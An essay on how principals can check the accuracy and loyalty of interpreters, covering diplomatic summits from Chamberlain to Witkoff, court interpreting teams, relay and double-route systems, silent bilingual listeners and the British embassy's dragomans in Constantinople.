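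The next meeting began a week later in Bad Godesberg. Hitler threatened war if he did not get his way by 1 October, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Neville Chamberlain Meets with Hitler at Berchtesgaden*. Schmidt interpreted again, and the Auckland Star's *All-Night Talk At Godesberg* (1938) reports that he spent 90 minutes with Chamberlain. But this time the British diplomat Ivone Kirkpatrick made his own record. The German historical study *Der Höhepunkt der Krise und die Münchener Konferenz* uses Kirkpatrick's record to reconstruct the last conversation, which ran until 1:45 in the morning. Hitler's memorandum had demanded that the evacuation of the Sudetenland begin on 26 September and end on 28 September, but he agreed to change it when Chamberlain and his adviser Horace Wilson told him this was impossible. If Schmidt had again been the only other person present,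 the British would have had only Chamberlain's memory to set against a German account of what Hitler had conceded.

Richard Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger routinely relied on Soviet and Chinese interpreters. Kissinger called criticism of this "nonsensical". He pointed out that three of his staff knew Russian and that several people on Brezhnev's side of the table knew English. When the Soviet interpreter, Sukhodrev, had trouble with a word, several people helped him at once.

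Kissinger's defence is reasonable for the meetings that his Russian speakers attended, because they could have noticed a false rendering without interpreting themselves. The English speakers on the Soviet side were a poorer safeguard. They could supply a missing word but had no reason to expose a distortion that favoured their side. Neither group was present when Nixon met Brezhnev alone.

Kissinger himself wanted a check when the exact wording mattered. While the two sides were drafting a communiqué in Shanghai in February 1972, the Chinese vice-minister proposed reading it out in Chinese, sentence by sentence, with Ji giving the English so that the Americans could check it against their own text. Kissinger agreed, but asked for a copy in Chinese so that an American interpreter could look at it before it became official.

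Baigorri-Jalón and Fernández-Sánchez consider Nixon's practice risky, but they also offer an argument in favour of the foreign interpreters. They argue that accuracy served both governments because each wanted the other to understand its message. The transcripts show how careful Ji could be. When Kissinger briefed the Chinese on forces near their border, Ji asked whether the distances were in nautical miles. Kissinger supposed they were, and asked what the difference was. Ji told him that a nautical mile was a little longer. But Ji's question made Kissinger's information clearer to the Chinese, his employers. The same care would not have obliged him to point out an ambiguity in a Chinese promise.

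Donald Trump talked to Putin without an American interpreter at the 2017 Group of 20 summit in Hamburg, in a conversation the White House did not disclose until later. Zarechnak said no president since Nixon had done this in such a setting. Trump did so again, briefly, at the 2018 summit in Buenos Aires, according to *Dear Negotiation Coach*, an interview published by the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School with Sanda Kaufman, who studies negotiation and has worked as an interpreter. Putin understands English but Trump does not understand Russian, so only Putin could judge the interpreter. Kaufman adds that a listener who understands the original words has more time to think about a reply than one who has to wait for the interpretation.

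Steve Witkoff, Trump's special envoy, does not speak Russian. According to an NBC News report that the American Translators Association summarised in June 2025, he used Kremlin interpreters instead of an American one at long meetings with Putin about the war in Ukraine on 11 February, 13 March and 11 April 2025. The White House replied that he "abides by all security protocols in coordination with the State Department", which does not deny the report.

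Even Witkoff seems to have been unsure of the interpreter's allegiance at a fourth meeting later in April. The Moscow Times' *Trump Officials Alarmed by Envoy's Solo Talks With Putin* (2025) reports that he can be heard in a Kremlin video asking whether the one person on his side of the table was "from the embassy". The New Times' *At the negotiations in Moscow, the interpreter for Trump's special envoy* (2025) identified Witkoff's interpreter as an employee of the Russian Foreign Ministry and of RT, the Russian state broadcaster. If that is right, the Russians supplied both interpreters, though the seating made it look as if each side had its own. Agreement between the two would then have given Witkoff no assurance that the interpreting was accurate, because both worked for the Russian side.

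Michael McFaul, a former American ambassador to Moscow who speaks Russian, said that he had heard Kremlin and American interpreters at the same meetings and that their language was "never the same". Two good interpreters also choose different words, so this does not show that the Kremlin's interpreters are inaccurate. One official in the NBC report made a stronger complaint, that Witkoff would not know what Putin and the interpreters were saying if they spoke to each other in Russian.

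Kaufman gives an example of such asides. She once interpreted between an American businessman and foreign officials who were refusing to pay him for pig vaccines. The officials talked freely in front of her about how to avoid paying, perhaps because she came from their country and they assumed she would not give them away. She translated all of it for the businessman in a flat tone. He broke off the talks and got American officials to help him recover his losses. As she says, this was her choice, and an interpreter working for the officials would probably have chosen differently.

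The Americans had their own interpreter when Witkoff returned to the Kremlin in January 2026. In *Trump's interpreter was sent to talks at the Kremlin*, Sokol, Sadykov and Koshkina (2026) recognised the man who had interpreted for Trump at his Alaska summit with Putin the previous August, as well as the Russian Foreign Ministry employee who had interpreted for Witkoff earlier. The Russian state news agency RIA Novosti reports in *Работавший в Анкоридже переводчик был на встрече Путина с Уиткоффом* (2026) that a Russian journalist asked Trump's interpreter whether he was from the American embassy. He replied, "Yes, from the American side."

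Even with the right interpreter, a principal can be hard to interpret if he does not pause. Ананьева (2026), in *Зарубин рассказал, как Уиткофф заговорился на встрече с Путиным в Кремле*, reports for Russian state media that at a Kremlin meeting in November 2026, Witkoff talked at length and forgot to pause, while the interpreter wrote busily and then had to render a huge block at once. Long passages also strain the checker, who has to remember everything that was said to notice what is missing. Kaufman advises negotiators to pause often.

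### The interpreter's notes

An interpreter at a private meeting is also a witness. Pavel Palazhchenko interpreted for Gorbachev at all ten of his summits with American presidents. In Zhelgulev's *Like the failed summit before the Cuban Missile Crisis*, he explains that when no aides attended, the interpreter also had to write up the conversation. He worked from his notes and memory, and as far as he knew, nobody used a tape recorder. He could also give his minister his impression of the other side. After a 1986 meeting between Reagan and the Soviet foreign minister Shevardnadze, with only their interpreters present, Shevardnadze took him to a secure room and asked how he thought it had gone.

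When each side brings an interpreter, each government gets its own account of the conversation. American diplomats call theirs a memorandum of conversation. McFaul said that after every meeting he attended, he went over the conversation with the interpreter to get this memorandum exactly right, which he could not have done with a Russian official.

When Nixon met Brezhnev, only the Soviet side had an interpreter. Interpreters wrote the reports, Obst said, so there was no American record of what the two men discussed. At their first meeting in 1972, Brezhnev insisted on seeing Nixon alone, and Nixon as usual brought no State Department interpreter. Nixon told Kissinger about the talk but did not dictate an official record. Kissinger had dismissed complaints about Soviet interpreters, but he found the practice "irksome" now that it excluded him too. He eventually asked Sukhodrev, the Soviet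 interpreter, to dictate an account to Kissinger's secretary, so the Americans' written record came from the man whose work they would have wanted to check.

A missing record may have caused trouble in August 2025. According to a Reuters account cited in The Kyiv Independent's *Witkoff misunderstood Putin's Ukraine land swap offer* (2025), Witkoff met Putin on 6 August without a State Department notetaker. He reported that Russia was offering to withdraw from the parts of Ukraine's Kherson and Zaporizhzhia regions that it occupied. The plan startled European leaders when they heard it the next day, because Putin had never publicly suggested anything like it. On 8 August, Witkoff told European security advisers that Putin had made no such offer. By then, Trump had welcomed the supposed progress and agreed to a summit with Putin, according to The New Times's summary of the Reuters report.

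Ukrainska Pravda's *Trump's envoy Witkoff may have misunderstood Putin's demands regarding ceasefire in Ukraine* (2025) relays an explanation from the German newspaper Bild. Putin had spoken of a "peaceful withdrawal", meaning that Ukrainian troops should leave, and Witkoff thought he meant Russian troops. An American interpreter could have asked on the spot whose troops Putin meant. But the accounts rest on anonymous officials, only one of whom mentioned the notetaker, and none of the accounts shows that the interpreter made a mistake. Witkoff may have misunderstood an accurate translation. In that case a second interpreter would have heard no error during the meeting, but Witkoff would probably have discovered the misunderstanding if he had gone through the conversation with her before reporting to Trump.

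An interpreter's notes are useful as a record only if the principal lets others see them. In 2017, according to the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School, Trump took his interpreter's notes after a meeting with Putin and ordered the interpreter to tell nobody what had happened. When the two presidents met in Helsinki in 2018, each had an interpreter but no notetaker. Fortune (2018) reports that Democrats in Congress tried to subpoena Trump's interpreter, Marina Gross, and that House Republicans blocked them. Adam Schiff, a leading Democrat, conceded that a subpoena was an extraordinary remedy, but said it was also extraordinary for a president to send his senior staff out and talk alone with an adversary.

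Kaufman recounts that an interpreter for Trump told National Public Radio she strongly disapproved of the subpoena. The interpreter believed that clients would stop trusting interpreters to keep their conversations confidential if her notes became public. Kaufman agreed that publishing the notes would set a bad precedent, unless everyone had accepted it at the outset. The risk to confidentiality is a strong argument against calling interpreters as witnesses. The interpreter also said that nobody else could read her shorthand, and that she was unlikely to remember the content even days later because she concentrated on the language. If so, the notes make a poor record unless the interpreter writes them up promptly, as Palazhchenko did. Obst said that interpreters' notes go to the National Archives, but historians would learn little from private shorthand.

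Interpreters have nevertheless given evidence. On 28 March 1946, Schmidt told the Nuremberg tribunal that he had attended a meeting between the German foreign minister Ribbentrop and the British ambassador Henderson on 30 August 1939, two days before Germany invaded Poland. He said he was there both to interpret and to take the record (Harvard Law School Nuremberg Trials Project, 1946).

### Time, leaks and intimacy

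Consecutive interpreting roughly doubles the length of a meeting. Before the Geneva summit of 1985, American and Soviet leaders needed eight hours for four hours of conversation. At Geneva they switched to simultaneous interpreting because Gorbachev had only two days and wanted to use them fully. A second interpreter adds only the time for an occasional correction, so a single interpreter working consecutively would also have needed eight hours.

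The delay did make checking easier, because the second interpreter could hear the whole original before the rendering began. At Geneva she would have had to follow both at once. Some negotiators liked the delay for other reasons. The Soviet foreign minister Gromyko was fluent in English but insisted on consecutive interpreting in formal meetings, and the Americans believed he used the extra time to plan what he would say next.

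Fear of leaks is the more serious reason for leaving an interpreter out. Nixon and Kissinger distrusted the State Department and did not want its interpreters to tell the secretary of state, William Rogers, what they had discussed. They succeeded, and Obst sometimes interpreted for Rogers in talks with foreign leaders about matters that the White House had kept from Rogers. But relying on a Soviet interpreter hid the conversation only from other Americans, since Moscow had a full account of it.

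Obst insisted that top American interpreters never tell outsiders what happened in a meeting. They need at least a top-secret clearance, and serious leaks by them seem to be rare. Still, Government Executive mentions Fred Burks, who resigned over secrecy in the administration of George W. Bush and later testified for an accused terrorist in Indonesia. Sukhodrev, Ji, Korchilov and Obst himself all published books about their work. Most of what the public knows about interpreters' mistakes at summits comes from such books, although a memoir published decades after the talks does less damage than a leak during them.

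Leaders also want to talk alone so they can say things they would not say in front of their staff, which Palazhchenko considers useful. Summits in his day usually began with a private talk of half an hour or an hour, often with three people on each side, before the full delegations joined. Diplomats deliberately left some questions for the leaders to settle. At Reykjavik in 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev agreed on the main terms of arms reductions that nobody had predicted, though the talks then stalled over missile defence. Gorbachev had an interpreter throughout. Leaders can have most of this privacy by sending out the aides and keeping both interpreters.

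Zarechnak recalled that Secretary of State George Shultz once decided to use only the Russian interpreter, and that Shevardnadze once asked to have only Zarechnak present. Each may have meant it as a sign of trust. That is a better reason to rely on one interpreter in a single conversation between ministers who meet often than in a first negotiation about a war. Jack Matlock, a former American ambassador to Moscow, took a harsher view of Nixon and Kissinger. He thought they wanted to take personal credit for any success and blur responsibility for failures.

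A government also needs interpreters good enough to send. When the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping visited the United States in 1979, Ji interpreted for him. *The New York Times* complained in an editorial called "The Indispensable Mr. Chi" that, seven years after Nixon had depended on Chinese interpreters in Beijing, the Americans still did not have enough qualified interpreters of their own, even on American soil.

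## Paired interpreters, relays and double routes

All-day trials and multilingual conferences need more than one interpreter, even when nobody distrusts the interpreters. Whether the extra interpreters protect the listener depends on how the organisers use them. In a pair, two interpreters with the same languages take turns, and the one who is resting can listen to the other. In a relay, an interpreter who does not know the speaker's language works from another interpreter's rendering. In a double route, the same speech reaches the listener by two separate paths, for example once directly from Russian and once through French, and this is the only one of the three arrangements that gives the listener two versions to compare.

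### Why interpreters work in pairs

Interpreters share the work mainly because they tire. NAJIT (2026), an American association of court interpreters and translators, wants courts to appoint two whenever a case may need more than 30 minutes of continuous simultaneous interpreting or 60 minutes of consecutive. One of the studies it cites is a pilot experiment that Barbara Moser-Mercer, Alexander Künzli and Marina Korac published in 1998. They assessed the quality of renderings and measured cortisol, a stress hormone, in interpreters working unusually long simultaneous turns. Longer turns seemed to raise stress and lower quality, with a risk of decline after about 30 minutes. But only five interpreters took part, and Korpal (2016), in *Interpreting as a Stressful Activity*, advises caution about generalizing the result.

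Other sources give different limits. The 2025 paper *Video Relay Service Interpreters' Experiences with Caller Behavior* says that performance declines after 20 to 30 minutes, while NAJIT's *When Perception is not a Reality* places serious errors of meaning at between 30 and 45 minutes. The desk manual from Loyola University New Orleans says that errors rise sharply after 20 minutes, yet it accepts a rest every hour and a half to two hours as the bare minimum. There is probably no single threshold, since a fast speaker with a strong accent will exhaust an interpreter sooner than a slow one.

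According to NAJIT, an interpreter whose quality is falling may carry on for another 30 minutes before realising it. Listeners are unlikely to notice either, because a tired interpreter can sound as competent as a fresh one. *Remote interpreting* (Moser-Mercer, 2005) compared the same interpreters working at a conference in Geneva on site and by video link from another building. They tired sooner when working remotely, and their renderings suffered mainly in meaning and completeness, while grammar, style and intonation hardly changed.

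The resting interpreter can watch for signs of fatigue that her working partner misses. But NAJIT tells her never to step in until her partner hands over, which leaves the decision to the person whose judgement may be failing. Agreeing beforehand to switch every 15 to 20 minutes, as NAJIT also recommends, largely avoids this problem.

### What the resting interpreter catches

The resting interpreter listens to both languages and compares them. If she notices a mistake in court, she signals to her partner with an agreed gesture or passes a note. If the mistake is serious, one of them asks the judge for permission to confer, and they decide together whether to correct the record. The pair therefore has a good chance of correcting an error within seconds or minutes. The checker also knows the case and has the documents in front of her. She is probably fresher than her partner, since in a study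 of conference interpreters that Korpal describes, stress was highest while they were at the microphone.

NAJIT wants the pair to announce any correction in the name of "the interpreter team". This avoids embarrassing either of them, but the judge does not learn who made the mistake or whether the two disagreed about it. Like the king whose translators conferred, the court receives a single agreed version. The two interpreters are also likely to make the same errors, because they prepare together and agree on how to translate recurring terms. This keeps the testimony consistent, but if they choose the wrong word for a type of weapon, both will use it all day and neither will object.

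Many interpreters are also reluctant to correct a colleague. Chmiel (2008), in *Boothmates Forever?*, surveyed 200 freelance conference interpreters with about 25 years' experience on average. When asked for help, 60% would always write down numbers for a partner, but 47% pointed out a partner's mistakes rarely, very rarely or never. Only 67% said they listened during their rest to help, and 45% left the booth to make phone calls, smoke or relax. If documents had arrived late, nearly all used the time to prepare, which kept them from listening closely to the current speech. About a fifth of the 1,000 people who were sent the survey replied, and if they were mainly those who cared about teamwork, the usual level of checking may be even lower.

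The working interpreter also has to understand the correction while listening and talking. White's 1955 *New York Times Magazine* article *The Interpreter* describes an American delegate at the United Nations who praised the growing number of privies in a poor country. The interpreter into French did not know the word and translated it as "private law". His colleague spotted the mistake and quickly passed him a note reading "W.C.", but the interpreter took this as an offer of a toilet break and wrote back that his colleague should run along, so the mistake went uncorrected.

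Partners who work in different places have more trouble helping each other. Chmiel, Spinolo and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of remote interpreting settings on interpreter experience and performance*, had 36 professionals interpret online under three conditions. The partner sat beside them, joined them in a virtual booth where the two could see and hear each other, or was elsewhere and could communicate only by typed chat. Accuracy was lowest with chat and about the same in the other two conditions. Fewer corrections may explain the lower accuracy, but so may the distraction of reading messages while interpreting. Earlier studies that Chmiel and colleagues review suggest that remote partners do check each other less. They often had difficulty hearing the speaker and their partner at the same time, which they needed to do to compare the two, and they seldom supplied each other with numbers,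 names or terms.

Two interpreters cost about twice as much per hour as one, but they save time. When a court can find only one, NAJIT recommends a 10-minute break after every 30 minutes of interpreting, so three hours of interpreting takes three hours and 50 minutes. A pair finishes in three hours, but the court pays for six interpreter-hours instead of nearly four. One interpreter is cheaper for a small hearing, but a pair may well cost less overall in a trial where a judge, a jury and several lawyers would have to wait during the breaks, even without counting the expense of an appeal over bad interpreting.

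Diplomats prefer each party to have its own interpreter, but NAJIT opposes this arrangement in court because an interpreter who serves a party is no longer neutral. A pair that serves the court protects better against fatigue and honest mistakes, but less well against deliberate distortion because the two interpreters have no opposing interests.

### Why a relay multiplies errors

Relays allow a meeting to go ahead when there are too few interpreters to cover every pair of languages directly. A conference in 20 languages has 380 directions of interpreting (20 × 19). If everything goes through English, the organisers need to cover only 38, 19 into English and 19 out of it. Courts use relays when nobody available can interpret directly. A witness who speaks an indigenous language of Mexico may need one interpreter into Spanish and another from Spanish into English.

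The second interpreter in a relay cannot check the first, because she does not know the original language and can only pass on what she receives. If each rendering loses 5% of the content, the listener gets 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, after two steps and about 86% after three. If the two interpreters instead each rendered the original directly, with independent error rates of 5%, both would be wrong on the same utterance only 0.25% of the time.

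Even good interpreters can change a speaker's meaning. In a Security Council debate that White describes, an Australian delegate's "I assume" became "I deduce" in French and "I consider" in Russian. Linguists thought nobody could have interpreted the exchange better. But an interpreter working from the French would start with a firmer claim than the Australian had made, and might make it firmer still.

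A more serious case arose at an early meeting of the four powers that had defeated Germany. The Soviet foreign minister, Molotov, made a suggestion, which the French interpreter correctly rendered as *nous demandons*, meaning "we request" or "we propose". Somebody then translated the French into English as "we demand", which upset everyone. The error arose only because the message had to pass through French, where *demandons* looks like the English "demand".

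When several booths depend on the same intermediate rendering, they all repeat its mistakes. Suppose a Finnish delegate at the conference in 20 languages offers to accept 30 inspections, but the English interpreter says 13. The other 18 booths work from the English and also say 13. Delegates who compare notes during the break will find that 19 language groups heard the same number. All 19 depended on one interpreter, so their agreement is much weaker confirmation than it appears.

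The second interpreter can still notice a rendering that makes no sense, and in consecutive interpreting she can ask about it. NAJIT recommends that everyone in a relay sit where they can hear both source languages. Someone who does not know the witness's language may then recognise a name, or notice that a long answer has shrunk to a few words. But the second interpreter cannot recognise a plausible mistake. Moser-Mercer lists relays among the main sources of stress for interpreters, so her rendering may also be less accurate than usual.

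A relay can be more accurate than direct interpreting, because the direct interpreter may not be able to do the job. Tuck (2010), in *Preserving Facts, Form, and Function*, describes relays for deaf witnesses who never fully acquired either a spoken language or a sign language. If a lawyer asks whether the witness took the train home that night, a hearing interpreter puts the question into American Sign Language for a second interpreter, who is usually deaf herself and skilled at communicating by gesture. She may show evening by holding one arm level as the horizon and lowering her clasped hands behind it as the sun. She and the witness go back and forth until she believes that he has understood the question and that she has understood his answer. She then signs the answer to the hearing interpreter, who speaks it in English.

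The question and answer together pass through four renderings, each of which may add an error. But the deaf interpreter can test the witness's understanding as she goes, and a hearing interpreter working alone might not be able to communicate with him at all. A 1999 study by Carolyn Ressler, which Tuck cites, compared this kind of relay with a hearing interpreter working alone. The two arrangements differed in pauses, eye gaze, head nods, fingerspelling and the number of signs, but these differences do not show which one conveyed the meaning more accurately. The 90% figure is therefore best taken as an illustration of what happens when every interpreter in the chain is equally good, rather than as a measurement.

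Relays also take more time. In consecutive interpreting, the room hears each statement three times instead of twice, so a minute of testimony takes about three minutes. If the proceedings are long enough to need a pair of interpreters for each step, the court has to find four.

### The Berlin system

A relay can serve as a check if the listener also has a direct rendering to compare with it. The foreign ministers of the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union had both when they met in Berlin in 1954. In the "Berlin system", as White describes it, interpreters rendered a Soviet delegate's words simultaneously into English and French while the other delegates listened through earphones. When he had finished, an interpreter rendered the speech again, consecutively and into only one Western language, such as French. Another interpreter simultaneously rendered that French version into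 English.

An American who knew no Russian heard the speech twice in English, once translated directly from the Russian and once through French. If the two versions differed, he knew that something might be wrong. The French delegates heard two French versions, both translated directly from the Russian. If the same system had been in place when "we request" became "we demand", the Americans would already have heard a milder version translated directly from the Russian and had reason to question the second.

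Suppose that every rendering is wrong in 5% of utterances and that the errors are independent. The direct English version is then wrong 5% of the time, and the version through French nearly 10%. Exactly one of them is wrong in about 14% of utterances, and in about two-thirds of those it is the one that came through French. The listener therefore has some reason to trust the direct version when the two disagree. But if he always trusts it, his error rate is still 5%, so to benefit from the second version he has to ask the speaker what was meant.

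The direct version may also be less reliable than this suggests, because it was simultaneous and the French one was consecutive. Moser-Mercer notes that many leading consecutive interpreters of the 1930s and 1940s refused to work simultaneously, claiming it was much less precise. They were defending their own method, and the hospital experiment by Gany and colleagues later favoured simultaneous interpreting. Still, an interpreter who has heard a whole diplomatic speech before starting may understand an obscure passage better than one who must render it immediately.

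The system's weak point was the listener's memory. The second English version began only after the speech had ended, so a delegate had to compare it with something he had heard perhaps 20 minutes earlier. He might notice that a request had become a demand, but he was unlikely to notice a changed preposition.

White says that the system put listeners "in a position to spot a discrepancy", but he gives no example of anyone doing so. The errors he does report from Berlin were in a written security treaty that the Soviets had offered in Russian and English. Charles Bohlen, the American ambassador to Moscow, who knew both languages, noticed that an "of" in the Russian had become an "in" in the English, which changed the conditions under which American troops could return to a demilitarised Germany. He also noticed that the English text prohibited the signatories from "entering" any alliance with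 conflicting aims, whereas the Russian text, which was the valid one, prohibited them from "participating" in one. The United States already belonged to NATO, so it could have stayed in under the English wording but would have had to leave under the Russian. Molotov apologised the next day, and Bohlen believed that the discrepancies were unintentional.

The double route probably would not have exposed either of these errors in a speech. Both depended on small differences in wording, and Bohlen could find them because he had both texts in front of him and could read them slowly.

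A double route also doesn't help when both interpreters misunderstand the speaker in the same way. In a disarmament debate, a Soviet delegate speaking quickly mentioned Hazel, a recent hurricane. Russian speakers pronounce the H in foreign names like a G, and the interpreters didn't realise he meant the storm. One said "gazelle" in English and the other said "antelope" in French. The two versions agreed in meaning, but both were wrong. The mistake was noticeable because an antelope had no place in a debate about disarmament. If the interpreters had instead misheard the word as the name of a plausible weapon, both versions would have sounded convincing.

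A second interpreter is unlikely to prevent a misunderstanding when the first interprets correctly but the texts or languages do not match. A French delegation once referred to a paragraph that had a different number in the English version. The interpreter correctly rendered the number he heard, and the British delegate spent 20 minutes arguing about the wrong paragraph. A second route would have given the British delegate the same number. An American once proposed to mention an "expanding economy" in the preamble to an agreement. The Russian phrase suggested an economy that expands by itself, which contradicted Marxist doctrine, and the Soviet delegate objected violently. A second interpreter would probably have chosen the same phrase.

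A double route is more useful when a word has two meanings and the interpreters choose different ones. In July 1945, the Japanese premier, Suzuki, described his government's response to the Allied demand for surrender with the word *mokusatsu*, which can mean either withholding comment or ignoring something. A Japanese news agency reported in English that the cabinet had decided to ignore the demand. White believes Suzuki meant "no comment" and mentions the theory that a correct translation could have brought peace without the atomic bombs. One word is weak evidence for that theory, but a second translator who chose "withhold comment" would at least have shown the Americans that the statement was ambiguous.

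The Berlin system took more time and staff than simultaneous interpretation alone. If each rendering took as long as the original, a half-hour Russian speech occupied the conference for an hour, compared with half an hour using only simultaneous versions. Giving the speech consecutively in both English and French would have taken an hour and a half. Each Russian speech required four renderings, two during the speech and two afterwards. Some interpreters could do more than one, but long sessions also required partners to relieve them.

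According to White, experts in diplomatic languages believed in 1955 that the world had no more than 120 fully qualified conference interpreters, and the United Nations employed 65. Conference interpreters had been known to work from ten in the morning until eight the next morning, with short breaks for lunch and supper.

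## Bilingual listeners who stay silent

A person who cannot interpret may still be able to check an interpreter, because checking requires understanding both languages but not producing a fluent rendering under pressure. An ambassador, a doctor or a juror may therefore be able to do this even when qualified interpreters are as scarce as they were in 1955. The listener compares the original with the rendering and privately tells the principal where they differed. Because the listener has no turn to prepare for, he can give the comparison his full attention.

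Unlike an official monitor, a silent bilingual listener has no power to stop the meeting and correct the interpreter. If he reports an error afterwards, the principal has to go back to the other side to correct it, which may be too late if the principal has already signed something. A note or a whisper during the meeting is faster, but it shows everyone in the room that somebody is checking.

### Whether the interpreter knows

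A listener's effect depends on whether the interpreter knows about him. Suppose somebody offers an interpreter one month's pay to distort a message. A listener would notice the distortion 80% of the time, and exposure would cost her two years' pay. If she is certain that a listener is present, taking the bribe would gain her one month's pay but lose her an average of 0.8 × 24, or about 19 months' pay. She would do better to refuse even if she thought there was only a 6% chance of a listener. If the bribe were worth ten months' pay, refusing would be better only if she put that chance above 52%. A bribe of two years' pay would be worth taking even if she were certain that a listener was present.

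Real interpreters do not calculate like this, but the example suggests that suspicion alone can deter small betrayals. A principal can create that suspicion by sending a listener to only one meeting in ten, provided the interpreter cannot tell which one.

A listener whom the interpreter does not suspect won't deter her from distorting what is said, but he hears how she normally works, because an interpreter who knows about a listener may be more careful than usual. The hidden listener also hears what the other side's officials say to each other when they think nobody understands, and nobody tries to bribe him. But the principal has to let some distortions pass while he gathers evidence, and he can seldom use the evidence without revealing its source. If he corrects a distortion that only a Russian speaker could have caught, the interpreter will guess that a Russian speaker was there.

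A Spanish colonial rule, usually dated to 1537, let an Indian litigant openly bring a bilingual companion to watch the interpreter. Because the litigant chose the companion, the companion had less reason than a court official to protect the interpreter. But he may not have dared to contradict the court's interpreter.

### Checking the dragomans in Constantinople

British ambassadors in Constantinople depended on dragomans for centuries. The embassy opened in 1583, and according to Berridge, no ambassador after the early years appears to have spoken Turkish. The dragomans were mostly Christians of Italian descent, born in the city and subject to the sultan, so they had good reason to fear the government they were dealing with.

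A silent bilingual listener could have checked only part of a dragoman's work. *The Dragoman Renaissance* (Rothman 2021) describes paintings of the sultan receiving an ambassador, with one or two dragomans interpreting at the ambassador's side. A member of the ambassador's staff who knew Turkish could have checked the rendering on such an occasion. But according to a caption in an album of 1723, which Rothman quotes, the interpreters of England, France, Venice and other powers went to the grand vizier's council almost daily to press their countries' interests. British dragomans also carried messages and negotiated alone, so if one reported that the vizier had refused, the ambassador had only the dragoman's word for it.

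Most ambassadors therefore kept other channels to the Ottoman government, which Europeans called the Porte, and in sensitive matters used them to bypass or check the dragomans. Some embassy officials knew enough Turkish to do part of a dragoman's work. They included Paul Rycaut and the treasurer Dudley North in the seventeenth century and the secretary David Morier in the early nineteenth. Embassy doctors were another channel. An ambassador could also speak to the Porte's chief dragoman if they had a language in common. Robert Liston, ambassador in 1794–95, shared Greek and Hebrew with him.

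The chief dragoman of the Porte was a useful but one-sided check on an embassy dragoman. He had reason to expose a colleague who misrepresented the Ottoman position, but little reason to expose one who had quietly weakened a British demand. If both dragomans gave the ambassador the same answer, the ambassador could be more confident in it, though less than if they had been independent, since the sultan had power over both.

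Merchants pressed for a more permanent check. The Levant Company, which traded with the Ottoman Empire and financed the embassy, had failed to get its grievances settled and suspected the dragomans of "want of zeal". In 1814 it complained of "their continual defeats". The defeats were weak evidence against the dragomans, because a stubborn vizier could have caused them as easily as a timid dragoman, and the company in London could not tell which was to blame. Five years later it suggested that if the foreign secretary, Lord Castlereagh, sent the ambassador new instructions, he should also send a similar note to the Ottoman representative in London. The Porte would then receive the complaint by two routes, one of which bypassed the dragomans.

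The company also wanted British dragomans, but an attempt in the 1640s to replace the local men had failed. Liston, who returned as ambassador in 1812, thought British recruits would have to come out at the age of ten or twelve, or fifteen at the latest, to learn perfect Turkish. He also did not want to dismiss all the local dragomans, because he thought their mild manner might win a point that an Englishman would lose by standing firm for the national character. An ambassador with a short temper could benefit from a dragoman who softened his language, and he would have lost that benefit if a check had stopped all softening.

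The British instead created the post of oriental secretary, for a British linguist who ranked above the dragomans. Terrick Hamilton went out to train as "Principal Interpreter" in about 1812. In 1817 Liston asked Castlereagh for a permanent post for someone born British and "perfectly master of the Turkish", who would make the ambassador "in some degree independent" of the local interpreters. Castlereagh agreed, and in his reply called Hamilton the oriental secretary.

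An oriental secretary could check the dragomans only "in some degree". He could compare a Turkish document with a dragoman's translation, or listen at an important audience. Robert Liston Elliot, who took over the post in 1820, had instructions to study the procedures of the Ottoman court and the courts of justice, which would have helped him judge whether a dragoman's account of a refusal was plausible. But the dragomans still did most of the daily business, and he could not check conversations he had not heard. He also had instructions to associate with the dragomans as he learned how to deal with Ottoman officials, so he may have picked up some of their mistakes along with their knowledge.

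Hamilton's own Turkish was another limit, as he was reportedly not an outstanding interpreter. A listener who only half understands a passage will miss errors in it and may object to correct renderings. Elliot was probably better, having learned the language in Constantinople as a youth. Liston said Elliot had acquired the accent "in perfection", but Liston was an old friend of Elliot's family, and Berridge does not mention him speaking any Turkish.

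An oriental secretary could not detect a leak by checking a dragoman's translations. When Stratford Canning returned to the embassy in 1826, he learned that his first dragoman, Francis Chabert, was strongly suspected of betraying its secrets to the Prussian envoy. Elliot had been oriental secretary for six years, but Chabert could have interpreted every conversation accurately and still repeated it to the Prussians afterwards.

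The British eventually trained their own dragomans at an academy that opened in 1877. The last two chief dragomans were both Catholics from the south of Ireland, and a former honorary attaché wrote in 1913 that one of them "loathes ... England". This does not show that he interpreted unfaithfully, but birthplace, which the British had long treated as a guide to loyalty, was at best a rough one.

### Bohlen at Dulles's side

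Charles Bohlen, the ambassador to Moscow, often sat beside the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, at conferences in the 1950s. White wrote in 1955 that Bohlen knew Russian as well as any other American. The conferences had interpreters, so Bohlen was free to listen. Everyone at the table could see him, so he was not a secret check, and the other delegations had their own experts. The French always brought Constantin Andronikov, who was highly articulate in Russian, French and English. The Soviets had Oleg Troianovskii, who had been partly educated in America.

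Interpreters had reason to care who was listening. One Soviet interpreter was soon retired after he turned "the puppet regime of Chiang Kai-shek" into a "scarecrow regime". White does not report who noticed the mistake, but someone must have for it to end his career.

Bohlen's rank probably made him a better listener than a junior linguist with equally good Russian. He knew American policy, so he could recognise when a small difference in wording had large consequences, as he did with the Soviet treaty text in Berlin. He could also speak to Dulles without worrying about overstepping his role. A young secretary might hesitate to interrupt a minister over a preposition, especially if she was only fairly sure of it. But the only errors White credits Bohlen with finding were in the written treaty, and we don't know how many he caught by ear.

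Knowing both languages is also not quite enough to judge an interpreter. A speaker at one meeting quoted a line from Pushkin's *Boris Godunov* about a vision of blood-spattered boys. The interpreter replaced it with the passage in which Macbeth imagines his bloody hand turning the sea red. White presents the substitution as a feat of interpreting, though a listener checking word by word would have reported a gross error. A United Nations interpreter told White that the job included cutting a speaker's padding and sometimes adding a few words of explanation. A listener who reports all such changes will raise so many false alarms that the principal stops paying attention.

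Even an excellent listener may not be able to tell why an interpreter departed from the original. An American interpreter who was supposed to translate a French delegate's insults into English repeated them in French by mistake. When the delegate heard them, he took them back. The interpreter admitted that he now found such apparent slips a good way to cool tempers. A listener would have reported a lapse of concentration, which was true the first time but would be wrong if the interpreter did it again on purpose.

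### A juror who spoke up

In American trials, some jurors may understand the language of a witness who testifies through an interpreter. They cost the court nothing extra and have sworn to decide the case fairly. The law nevertheless requires them to rely on the interpreter's English.

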